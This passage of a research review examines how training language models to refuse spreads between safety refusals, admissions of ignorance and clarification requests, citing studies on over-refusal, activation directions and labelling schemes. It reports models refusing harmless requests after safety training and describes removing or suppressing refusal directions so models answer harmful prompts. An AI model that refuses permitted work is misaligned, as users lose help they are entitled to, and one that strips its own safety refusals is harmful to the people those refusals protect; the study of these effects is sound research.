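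The model trained on rewritten data also refused some tasks that call for few facts. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and most of those were creative-writing tasks. This may be partly direct training rather than spillover, since some creative prompts may have received refusals in the training data. The method also requires the base model to be able to recall knowledge of a form, such as the syllable pattern of a haiku. On school maths problems, the model made slightly more mistakes than the version trained on the original data, but none of them were refusals.

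Becker and colleagues then held the refusals fixed and changed the answers. Each of three training sets combined the same 302 refusals with 1,777 answers. In the first set, the answers kept only factual claims that the base model had already learned. In the second, it had learned half the claims, and in the third, none. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the first set refused 214 times, the second model refused 13 times and the third 4 times.

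The number of refusal examples therefore does not determine on its own how often a model will refuse. Training on answers that go beyond what a model knows seems to teach it to answer anyway, which can cancel the effect of the refusals. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the answers with unknown claims also contained fewer claims. It still makes the invented answers in Jain and colleagues' contrast examples look more important, since those could have suppressed refusals in the same way.

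### Abstention that depended on an instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (December 2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, reported a case in which learned abstention did not spread at all. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, on trivia and maths questions, and made a quarter of the maths questions unanswerable. A correct answer to a short question scored 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a badly formatted response −0.2. Refusing an answerable question therefore scores better on average only when the model's chance of being right is below 10%.

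The training improved the behaviour it targeted. In the main configuration, Qwen3-4B went from recognising 54% of the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware benchmark to 97%, and from 6% of unanswerable maths problems to 74%. Early in training, the models learned to refuse, well before their answers became much more accurate.

The training may also have had a wider effect. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of requests and the trained MiMo model about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution learned from short questions. However, the models also trained on requests for long answers, where they earned the main reward only if evidence supported every factual claim. A refusal makes no factual claims, so it may have satisfied that rule, and the models could have learned to decline long requests from this training instead.

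The researchers then tested whether abstention depended on the wording of the prompt. They trained the model on a dataset in which half the prompts told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half did not. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to abstain only when told to. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers keep such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation.

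This result seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which refusals spread to questions that had nothing to do with time. The training method may account for part of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on refusals whether or not it would have produced them on its own. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces during training, so if the model never declined without being told to, it was never rewarded for doing so. The experiment did not test this explanation.

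### Safety training and harmless requests

Safety training can make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two safety-trained versions of it. The original model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the version trained with SafePATH refused 41.2% and the one trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4%. The original handled 72% of the plainly stated harmful requests safely, and both safety-trained versions handled all of them safely.

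SafePATH trains the model to begin with a short safety statement, and its training data also includes harmless examples. The large increase in refusals suggests that including harmless examples does not by itself protect a model. The comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show which part of either method caused the refusals.

Training on a narrower target still made the model refuse harmless prompts. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda or targeted persuasion, while still answering factual questions about politics. In one run, they trained it only on harmful political prompts paired with refusals. Its refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on such prompts, but also from 2% to 74% on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

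The same run reduced unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%. Refusals spread from political manipulation to other harmful topics, which a developer might welcome. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that this gain cannot be separated from the rise in false refusals. A model that refuses nearly every request that sounds alarming will do well on a test that contains only harmful requests.

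Such large increases can be avoided. López-Ávila and colleagues cite a published over-refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest for ThinkSafe, a method that trains the same model on refusals it generated itself. In their own experiments, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when they replaced ordinary answers from another dataset with answers written by Qwen3-8B and checked by a second model. Adding harmless prompts closely matched to the harmful ones also reduced false refusals.

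XSTest can't show whether training a model on safety refusals also makes it quicker to say "I don't know" about an obscure novel, or makes it stop asking for details it needs.

### Directions that remain largely untested

Most of the experiments above train one kind of refusal and then check whether the model also refuses questions it should answer. Jain, Zhou, Becker and their colleagues did this for uncertainty, and Fu, López-Ávila and their colleagues did it for safety. *R-Tuning* and the work by Becker and colleagues also show abstention spreading from one kind of unanswerable question to another. In those tests, though, the reason to abstain is always that the model has no reliable basis for an answer.

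There is much less evidence about spillover between uncertainty and safety. The CoCoNot group in the trivia experiment mixes safety requests with the others, so a change in safety refusals could be hidden inside the ten-point rise. To test the opposite direction, a researcher would need to train a model on safety refusals alone and then test it on questions about unknown facts, unclear requests and requests that need missing tools. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* comes close. It trained models on both kinds of refusal and found that the order mattered, but each finished model had learned both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one kind of training on the other.

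None of these experiments reports clarification requests as a separate outcome, so they could miss a model that starts apologising instead of asking questions. To detect this, researchers would have to count the model's questions separately, both when a request is missing a detail and when it is already clear.

The models in these experiments had between 3 and 13 billion parameters, and researchers trained most of them by supervised fine-tuning. Leading commercial assistants are larger and also go through extensive preference training or reinforcement learning. The weak effect of DPO in the trivia experiment and the failure of abstention without an instruction both suggest that spillover could differ in those assistants. Neither result shows that it would be smaller, because both concern how well the models learned the intended behaviour.

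In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations, without any training, to suppress abstention on unanswerable questions. The models then answered harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined. Training a model to say "I don't know" less often could conceivably have the same effect, which is a reason to test the link between uncertainty and safety.

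## Whether the kinds share machinery inside the model

If safety refusals and admissions of ignorance depend on the same components inside a model, training that changes one should tend to change the other. Several research groups have looked inside models that already produce both, and their results conflict, even for the same model. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, one group found the two kinds of refusal largely aligned, while another researcher found them almost unrelated.

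### Directions, angles and probes

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of a few thousand numbers, its activations, which every layer of the model updates. The activations at the end of the prompt matter most for refusal, because the model chooses the first word of its response from them. Researchers record these activations for prompts that have some property, such as being harmful, and for prompts that lack it. They then average each group and subtract:

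$$d = \frac{1}{|C^+|}\sum_{x \in C^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C^-|}\sum_{x \in C^-} h(x)$$

C⁺ is the group of prompts with the property, C⁻ is the group without it, and h(x) is the activations for prompt x at one layer. Adding the resulting direction, d, to the activations for a harmless prompt moves them towards those of the harmful group.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used harmful and harmless instructions to compute a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from a model's activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The study compared only harmful and harmless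 instructions, so it did not show whether the same direction also controls "I don't know" answers or clarification requests.

A difference of averages captures every way the two groups of prompts differ. If the harmful prompts are mostly instructions and the harmless ones mostly questions, d partly reflects that difference in form.

The usual way to compare two directions, say d_K for missing knowledge and d_S for safety, is the cosine of the angle between them:

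$$\cos(d_K, d_S) = \frac{d_K \cdot d_S}{\lVert d_K \rVert \, \lVert d_S \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. Itai and colleagues found cosines of about 0, give or take 0.02, between random directions and the directions they had computed. A cosine of 0.19 is therefore well above chance, although the angle is still 79 degrees. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

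d_K and d_S can share a component even when their cosine is low. Suppose each consists of the same component s plus a component of its own, and all three components are at right angles to one another. If the three components have equal lengths, the cosine is 0.5. If each separate component is twice as long as s, the cosine falls to 0.2, although s has not changed. Prompts that differ in topic or format can lengthen the separate components even when the model refuses in the same way.

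Another tool is the probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold. To test transfer, researchers train a probe to tell refused safety prompts from harmless ones, then apply it unchanged to questions about missing knowledge, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. High accuracy shows that some feature separates the groups in both cases, but that feature could be refusal or anything else the prompts have in common. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a threshold that suits one set of prompts can be wrong for another even if the weights suit both.

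Neither a cosine nor a probe shows that the model uses the information. Researchers test that with steering, changing the model's activations along a direction as it runs and checking whether its responses change.

### Evidence for a shared component

The strongest evidence for shared machinery comes from Son and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. In an example from their prompt-generation instructions, a user wants the phone number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel, or Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building. In the matching controls, the user wants the number of the Library of Congress or the building's management office. A model should say that it has no number for the character and decline to look up the neighbour, but it can help with both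 controls.

The researchers began with 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts and ended with 213 complete sets. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both as released and after extra training on the two kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six versions refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, which removed 56 of the remaining 269 sets.

To get a direction for each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the control prompts from those for the refusal prompts. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. They also split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a separate part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they are not additional evidence.

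Probes trained on the model's activations could tell whether it would refuse much more easily than why. A probe that separated all refusal prompts from all controls beat one trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45, where the largest possible lead is about 0.5. A probe that separated knowledge refusals from safety refusals led by only 0.11.

Probes trained on safety refusals were right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, about as often as on new safety prompts, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts. This gap existed before the extra training, persisted whichever kind the models learned first, and reappeared in two newer models. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies mostly on the shared component, whereas knowledge refusal also depends on signals of its own.

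The prompts may explain some of the alignment between the two directions. A model presumably has no record of Sarah Johnson's phone number either, so a probe trained on such requests may partly detect missing knowledge. The controls could also have made the directions more alike. The instructions for writing them recommended public institutions for both kinds, and in the phone example both edits replace a person with an institution. If many sets follow this pattern, some of the alignment reflects the difference between people and institutions.

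Son and colleagues checked whether shared wording explained the result. The two kinds of refusal prompt had less similar activations than the two kinds of control, the opposite of what shared wording would produce. That check would not detect an edit common to both pairs. A separate collection of 125 sets, based on XSTest, gave a cosine of 0.76 and a similar gap in transfer in a newer Qwen model, so the findings do not depend on one collection of prompts.

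The kinds diverge most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary. The direction common to the kinds pointed towards words such as "sorry" and "regret" and away from "yes" and "sure". The direction separating the kinds had "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. They describe the model as committing to refuse and then specifying its grounds. However, the gap in transfer appears from the early layers on, so the order may be less strict than this implies.

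Itai and colleagues added ambiguity to the comparison. They computed separate directions for ambiguity, knowledge and safety, each from 64 pairs of prompts like those about *Casino Royale*, *Starlight Reverie* and the front-door lock. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the cosine was 0.19 between knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. All three are above chance but far below the alignment that Son and colleagues measured.

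Steering the model's activations along the knowledge or safety direction nevertheless altered abstention for both other reasons. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected abstention on knowledge questions but not safety refusals. In one example, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character. After steering along the safety direction, it confidently named an invented actress. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so general disruption does not explain the results.

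### Evidence for separate directions

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared the directions for safety refusal and epistemic abstention in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but epistemic abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If one direction controlled both behaviours, abstention should have fallen sharply too.

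The test was less conclusive for the epistemic direction. A probe could identify the epistemic prompts perfectly from their activations, but removing the direction had only a weak effect on the model's behaviour. The direction therefore reflects a real difference between the prompts but is not the main cause of abstention. Its low cosine similarity with the safety refusal direction may therefore be weak evidence about the mechanism that makes the model abstain.

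In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no valid answer under the rules of mathematics or a programming language. For example, the cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, but models sometimes gave it as 0. Du and Hu wanted to know whether the models failed to notice the problem or noticed it and answered anyway.

Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Given one impossible question and one answerable one, a single direction computed before the model had written anything ranked the impossible question higher about 94% of the time on average. This direction had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent impossibility, but that the mechanism behind trained safety refusal does not use this signal.

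The figure of 0.087 depends on a filtering step. Before computing the impossibility direction, Du and Hu removed the main ways in which answerable questions differ among themselves, such as topic and format. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.24, and in one case it reached 0.78. About four fifths of the unfiltered overlap came from the variation they removed. Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to isolate impossibility, but its effect here shows how much the form of the prompts can raise a cosine.

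Du and Hu also computed a direction from behaviour. Using only impossible questions, they compared cases where the model pointed out the problem with cases where it answered anyway. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the direction for recognising impossibility and 0.08 with the one for safety refusal. But the models almost never used standard refusal language for these questions. Explaining that a value is undefined is closer to a correct answer than to "I can't help with that", so the result may not extend to questions that a model declines with an apology.

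### One control, different wordings

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of non-compliance, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, and CoCoNot's incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the categories concerning missing abilities or information formed another.

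Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to at least 92% for both harmless requests and requests that called for a refusal. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker in the other two models, where it produced refusal rates between 47% and 70%. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single knob that makes the model refuse more of everything when turned up, whichever category the direction came from.

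The wording of the responses varied with the direction used. The direction for humanizing requests made the model stress that it is not human, and the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Directions from the safety categories produced moral objections or warnings about harm. A user would learn something different from each, but the main measure counted them all as refusals. The comparison also used changes strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything, so the refusal rates could hardly differ.

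Removing directions revealed more separation between the kinds of refusal than adding them did. Without the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the CoCoNot requests that did not concern safety, so those refusals must rely partly on something other than the safety direction.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active more often when a model rightly refused than when it rightly complied. They found a small core of features that recurred across categories and many more that were specific to one or a few. Some core features seemed to concern harm when the examples came from a safety dataset and missing abilities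 when they came from CoCoNot. A language model helped write these descriptions, so they are less certain than the overlap.

Lim and colleagues found a similar difference in wording between abstention and safety refusal. They took directions for three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises) and extracted the component that the three had most in common. Adding it made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had been answering. The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention component added, it replied that there was no record of any such person. With the safety direction instead, it replied, "I can't provide information on that."

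The answer is Cleopatra, so the abstention component made the model deny a true premise. The model had become more likely to abstain but no more accurate about when to abstain, much like the model that Zhou and colleagues trained to say "I don't know".

### Why the measurements disagree

The studies differ in what they subtract from what, and the cosines follow that choice closely.

| Study | Prompts behind the directions | Cosine |
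|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Matched sets in which every model refused and answered as intended | 0.70–0.79, knowledge and safety |
| Joad and colleagues | Most categories compared with the same harmless prompts | Typically 0.4–0.6, between categories |
| Itai and colleagues | Pairs with a shared template, not selected by the model's behaviour | 0.19, knowledge and safety |
| Du and Hu | Impossible and answerable questions, whether or not the model noticed | 0.087, impossibility and safety |
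| Aaliyan | Contrasting pairs for safety and for missing knowledge | 0.049 on average, abstention and safety |

One difference between the studies is whether their directions capture only the recognition of a condition or also the decision to refuse. Du and Hu's main direction separates impossible questions from answerable ones. The models often answered both, so this direction can only capture recognition. Son and colleagues kept prompts that every model refused, so their directions also include what leads to the refusal. A model could recognise an invented novel and a dangerous request in separate ways and still use the same components to produce "I'm sorry". The recognition signals would then look unrelated, while directions computed from refusals would overlap.

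*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the recognition side can work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces a circuit that by default leads the model to say it can't answer. Features that represent familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch this default off. A name like Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch it off even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes something up. By intervening on the circuit, the researchers could induce both refusals and invented answers.

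On this account, the model abstains on *Starlight Reverie* because nothing in the question turns off its default of not answering. A request about picking locks contains only familiar things, so some other signal would have to stop the model from answering. Abstention and safety refusal would then have different triggers, but they might still converge later in the model's computation.

How the prompts are matched also affects the numbers. Son and colleagues matched prompts across the two kinds of refusal, so the same wording, such as a request for a phone number, might appear in both. Itai and colleagues matched prompts only within each kind. Their knowledge questions came from a dataset of search queries and their safety prompts from a list of harmful instructions. In the lock-picking pair, the harmless version is about a meal plan, so the safety direction also contains a change of subject.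 Such differences add to the separate components and lower the cosine. Matching also affected behaviour, since steering had less effect when Itai and colleagues recomputed their directions from unmatched datasets.

A shared comparison group has the opposite effect. Most of the directions that Joad and colleagues computed subtract the average of the same harmless prompts. Suppose two categories of refusal have nothing in common, and write their directions as u₁ − w and u₂ − w, where w is whatever is distinctive about the harmless prompts. If u₁, u₂ and w have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, then

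$$\cos(u_1 - w,\; u_2 - w) = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\lVert w \rVert^2} = 0.5$$

This value lies in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report. Real activations are less regular than the idealized case, and the clusters the team found must come from differences between the categories, since the harmless prompts were mostly the same across them. Still, with this design, a cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence of shared machinery.

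The studies also chose layers differently, which widens the gap between their figures. Son and colleagues report alignment at the layer where it was highest. Aaliyan's 0.049 is an average over all layers, and the highest value in any layer was 0.183. Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where steering worked best, so their figure for knowledge and safety compares a direction from layer 19 with one from layer 17.

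Differences between models explain less. Son and colleagues measured 0.71 for Gemma 2 9B at their best layer, while Aaliyan found 0.12 for the same model at the layer that mattered most for safety, so the prompts and the method must account for most of that gap. Models seem to differ in how strongly they respond to steering. When Son and colleagues added their directions to harmless prompts, refusals rose a great deal in Llama and much less in Gemma.

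These explanations fit the results, but no study has varied one factor at a time. A direct test would be to recompute the directions on the sets that Son and colleagues discarded, in which some models answered a prompt they should have refused. If the directions no longer aligned, the original alignment would have come from the decision to refuse, not from recognising that something was wrong.

### Protecting refusal while training for truthfulness

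The behaviours are not independent, even though their directions are partly separate. Lim and colleagues found that weakening abstention also weakened safety refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that pushing a model towards truthfulness weakened safety refusal too.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals, so an update aimed at the false answers changed both. Their remedy separates the two signals before training starts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, pass the overlapping heads' activations through it, and keep the features tied to refusal, discarding any that also track false answers. The remaining features define a subspace S, a set of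 directions for training to leave alone. At each training step they remove the part of the gradient g that lies in this subspace:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

Here Π_S(g) is the projection of the gradient g onto S. The model can still learn the new task, but only through changes that do not point along the refusal features.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning it on common-sense questions. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 0.8% of the harmful prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. The figure was 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 0.6% when the refusal features were protected. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests rose from 67% to 76% with LoRA and to 75% with protection. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the protected model did slightly better than the original and the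 LoRA model slightly worse.

The gap between 0.8% and 0.6% is about one prompt, so the method preserved safety but did not measurably improve it. The method also used 200 harmful prompts that the ordinary run did not have. Mahmoud and colleagues report a 19-point accuracy gain over plain supervised fine-tuning, but the seven scores they list for that baseline average 69%, not the stated 56%, which reduces the gain to about 6 points.

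The remedy protects safety refusal from training on facts, but nobody has shown that it would protect abstention or clarification requests from safety training. The experiments measured truthfulness by correct answers, so they do not show whether the model became better at admitting ignorance. Features that support refusal in general may also support needless refusals, so protecting them could preserve both. The method also requires a trained sparse autoencoder, which Mahmoud and colleagues note may make it impractical at scale.

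### Shared representation and its possible causes

Even a large shared component would not show that pooled training created it. Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.71 to 0.79 in the three models as released. Companies had trained those models on both kinds of refusal, mostly with undisclosed data, so outsiders can't tell whether the signals were pooled. The researchers then trained each model further on a separate dataset for each kind, and the cosines fell only slightly, to between 0.70 and 0.75. Separate training did not remove the overlap, but the models already had it when that training began.

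Some of the structure may come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. People apologise in similar words whether they don't know something or don't want to help, and a model could learn a shared representation of declining from that text alone. Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models refuse many harmful requests before any instruction training.

Du and Hu compared six models with versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The cosine between the directions for recognising impossibility and for refusing on safety grounds was on average only 0.04 higher after instruction training. This shows that the angle between two such directions can be largely settled before anyone labels refusals for training. Because these two directions were nearly unrelated both before and after, the comparison shows an early origin for separation but not for sharing.

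Spillover is possible even when the directions are separate, because a direction summarises average activations at one layer, whereas the kernel that Lu and colleagues measured depends on gradients. Two prompts could have similar gradients even if the directions computed from their groups are at right angles. Safety probes work on knowledge refusals, which suggests that safety training might spread to "I don't know" more easily than the reverse. But a probe can't show what training would do, because it only reads activations and does not change the model.

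None of these studies made the comparison needed to isolate the effect of pooling, which would involve training two copies of the same base model on the same requests. One copy would learn the same apology and refusal label for every reason, and the other would learn to ask, admit a limit or decline as the request required. Pooling would be the likely cause if the directions moved closer together only in the first copy. If they moved equally in both, the requests themselves or earlier training would be better explanations.

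## Labelling training examples by the reason for non-compliance

Developers can only train asking, abstaining and declining as separate behaviours if their data records which one each request calls for. A labeller, whether a person or a language model, can work this out with four questions:

1. Would the request be acceptable if it were clear and the model were able to fulfil it?
2. Is a detail missing that the user could supply?
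3. Does the model have the knowledge and tools that the request needs?
4. Given these answers, which response should the model learn?

The first question sets aside everything the model lacks, so a "no" can only mean an objection. The second comes before the third because a labeller often can't tell whether the model knows the answer until the user's request is clear.

| Request | Acceptable in principle? | Detail missing? | Knowledge and tools? | Response to train |
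|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did *Casino Royale* come out? | Yes | Yes, which film | Yes | Ask which film, or give both dates |
| Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Yes | No | No record of the novel | Say so and name no author |
| Summarise the article at this link | Yes | No | No browsing tool | Say that it can't open links and ask for the text |
| Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | No | No | Yes | Decline openly and suggest a locksmith |

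A request that passes the first three questions should get an ordinary answer. If it resembles a request that fails, it can serve as a contrast example.

The answers go out of date at different times. A new policy can change the first, and a new browsing tool changes the third. For questions of fact, nobody can tell from the request alone whether a model knows the answer, so developers have to test the model, as *R-Tuning* did, and then test its successor too. It therefore makes sense to store each label with a record of the policy, model and tools it was based on.

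The intended response needs its own label, because a model can notice a problem without responding well to it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. The Claude models asked most often, but even they asked about at most about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without context.

### Sixteen categories of refusal

Von Recum and colleagues started with existing refusals in public training data and asked why the model had refused.

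Of the 16 categories, 14 are reasons for refusing. One of the other two marks responses that are not refusals, and the second covers an exception that lets a model translate or reformat material the user supplies. Six of the 14 concern what a model should not do: disobey the developer's instructions, help break the law, spread hazardous information, infringe intellectual property, invade privacy, or produce explicit or offensive content.

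The remaining eight categories concern what a model cannot do. It may lack a modality, such as image output, or a skill, such as multiplying large numbers. It may lack information because the event happened after the training data ended, nobody knows the answer, the fact was not in the training data, or the user left out context. The last two categories are a missing identity, as when a user asks for the model's favourite colour, and an invalid premise, as in a question about the Pope of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich.

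These categories record the reason for non-compliance but not the type of response. In one example labelled as missing context, the model asks for the user's city so that it can find a nearby restaurant. In another with the same label, it says that it cannot determine a friend's favourite film. The first response is a clarification request, while the second is closer to abstention.

The researchers collected a small set of refusals by hand and with a language model. They searched six public datasets for similar examples, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the search with the enlarged set. This gave them 8,650 refusals, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o proposed labels, and one of eight annotators checked each example. 72% of the refusals had one label and 26% had two. Overlap between categories may be more common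 than that, because GPT-4o began by suggesting a single category and annotators got the same credit for each finished example, however many labels they gave it.

Four annotators then labelled 501 of the refusals independently, without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Each annotator's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61, short of the 0.67 that von Recum and colleagues treat as sufficient. All four annotators chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals. For 10%, they chose at least four different categories between them.

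The researchers deliberately made the sample difficult by picking varied and unusual refusals to test their scheme. Many refusals were also just one short sentence with no explanation, so the annotators had to guess the reason from the request. Some categories require knowledge that annotators don't have. For example, they can't distinguish a gap in the training data from an event after its cutoff without knowing what the data contained. The researchers suggest that some users of the scheme may want to merge the categories for missing information.

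Agreement can be much higher when the task is simpler. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason the response gives: a lack of capacity, the model's rules, the ethics of the request, or no reason at all. Two coders agreed on this label for all 100 responses they compared. A GPT-5.5 judge later matched the final human label on 72 of the 77 responses that did not comply. However, all the requests were harmful, and the coders never had to infer an unstated reason.

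Developers who reuse old refusals as training data have to infer the reason for each one. Across the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, 23% of refusals gave no reason. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the figure was 92%. Refusals without a stated reason are the most likely to make a model merge the different reasons during training, and the hardest to label afterwards. Developers can avoid this problem by labelling each request before anyone writes the response.

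Von Recum and colleagues also wanted a cheap way to label large datasets. They had a language model write 8,000 pairs of requests and refusals for each of 13 reasons for non-compliance, covering 992 narrow scenarios. They left out refusals based on a developer's instructions, which most public datasets do not include. They then expanded the 104,000 pairs to about 7.2 million by rewording the requests and responses.

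The researchers trained two classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on the refusals that had four human labels. The better classifier, which uses embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), matched the majority label 52% of the time and at least one annotator's label 78% of the time. The other, built on an older language model called BERT, matched them 37% and 52% of the time. Mistral Large and GPT-4o, the best general-purpose models tested, matched the majority label about as often as the embedding classifier. Labelling 1,000 refusals cost about $10 with GPT-4o and half a cent with the embedding classifier.

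An accuracy of 52% is far above chance (about 8%) but too low for assigning training labels without a person checking them. The result for GPT-5.5 suggests that newer judges would do better, though GPT-5.5 had an easier task, with only four options.

The researchers surveyed public training data but could not establish what share of refusals falls under each reason. That would have required many annotators to label a large random sample, which the team considered infeasible. They found no refusals of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and many of the examples they did find contained errors or inconsistencies. Refusals appealed to ethics alongside a more specific reason so often that the researchers dropped ethics as a separate category.

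### A pipeline that checks only for harm

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on real conversations instead of preference pairs. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, read each user's next message and inferred how satisfied the user was with the previous response. The reward models learned to predict this satisfaction level. But users also complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, so the researchers added a step to correct the satisfaction labels in those cases.

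The first question in the prompt for this step is whether the model declined, and "I am unable to" is among the phrases that count as declining. If the model did decline, the next question is whether the request was harmful. Refusing a harmful request counts as correct, and refusing a harmless one counts as a "False Refusal". The prompt has no option for a model that lacked the knowledge or means to comply. Suppose a user asks about *Starlight Reverie*, the model honestly replies, "I am unable to find any record of that novel", and the user complains. That reply would be labelled a false refusal under the prompt's rules.

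The "False Refusal" verdict seems to change little. Peng and colleagues ran the check only on responses that users had rejected or corrected, and used it to fix about 572 labels where the refusal was justified. They describe no other use of the verdict, so the reply about the novel would presumably keep the low score from the user's complaint. The check protects justified safety refusals from annoyed users, but not honest admissions of ignorance.

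The researchers had also filtered out conversations that needed images, external tools or outside documents. This filter would remove most replies such as "I can't open that link" before the check, but questions about unknown facts and requests with a missing detail could remain.

The 572 corrections had a large effect given that they make up only about 0.3% of the dataset's 186,000 examples. Peng and colleagues trained the smaller of their two reward models with and without them, then tested whether each version preferred the right response on the RM-Bench benchmark.

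| Test prompts | Better response | Right without the corrections | Right with the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The paper discusses the improvement on harmful prompts but not the loss on harmless ones. Although the corrections concerned only refusals of harmful requests, the reward model became more likely to prefer the wrong response to harmless requests. This would be expected if it had partly learned to score refusals higher whatever the request. Neither group of prompts tests honest admissions of a limit, so the effect on those is unknown.

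The same pooling occurs in prompts used to measure refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a judge prompt from OR-Bench with a single class for responses saying the model "cannot/will not answer". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, point out that evaluations without a label for clarification often score a clarifying question as a refusal. They use six labels, including one for clarification.

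The judge sees only the response, so it can tell a question from a refusal but could not check a claimed limit, because "I can't open that link" reads the same whether or not the model had a browser. Labelling training examples by reason also requires the request and a list of the model's tools.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller set of labels for responses to questions that cannot be answered from an image. The labels distinguish refusals that cite insufficient evidence, cite safety, or give no clear reason. A separate flag marks responses that combine refusal language with an attempted answer, because a single label would miss one of the two behaviours a model could learn from them.

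### Requests with more than one reason

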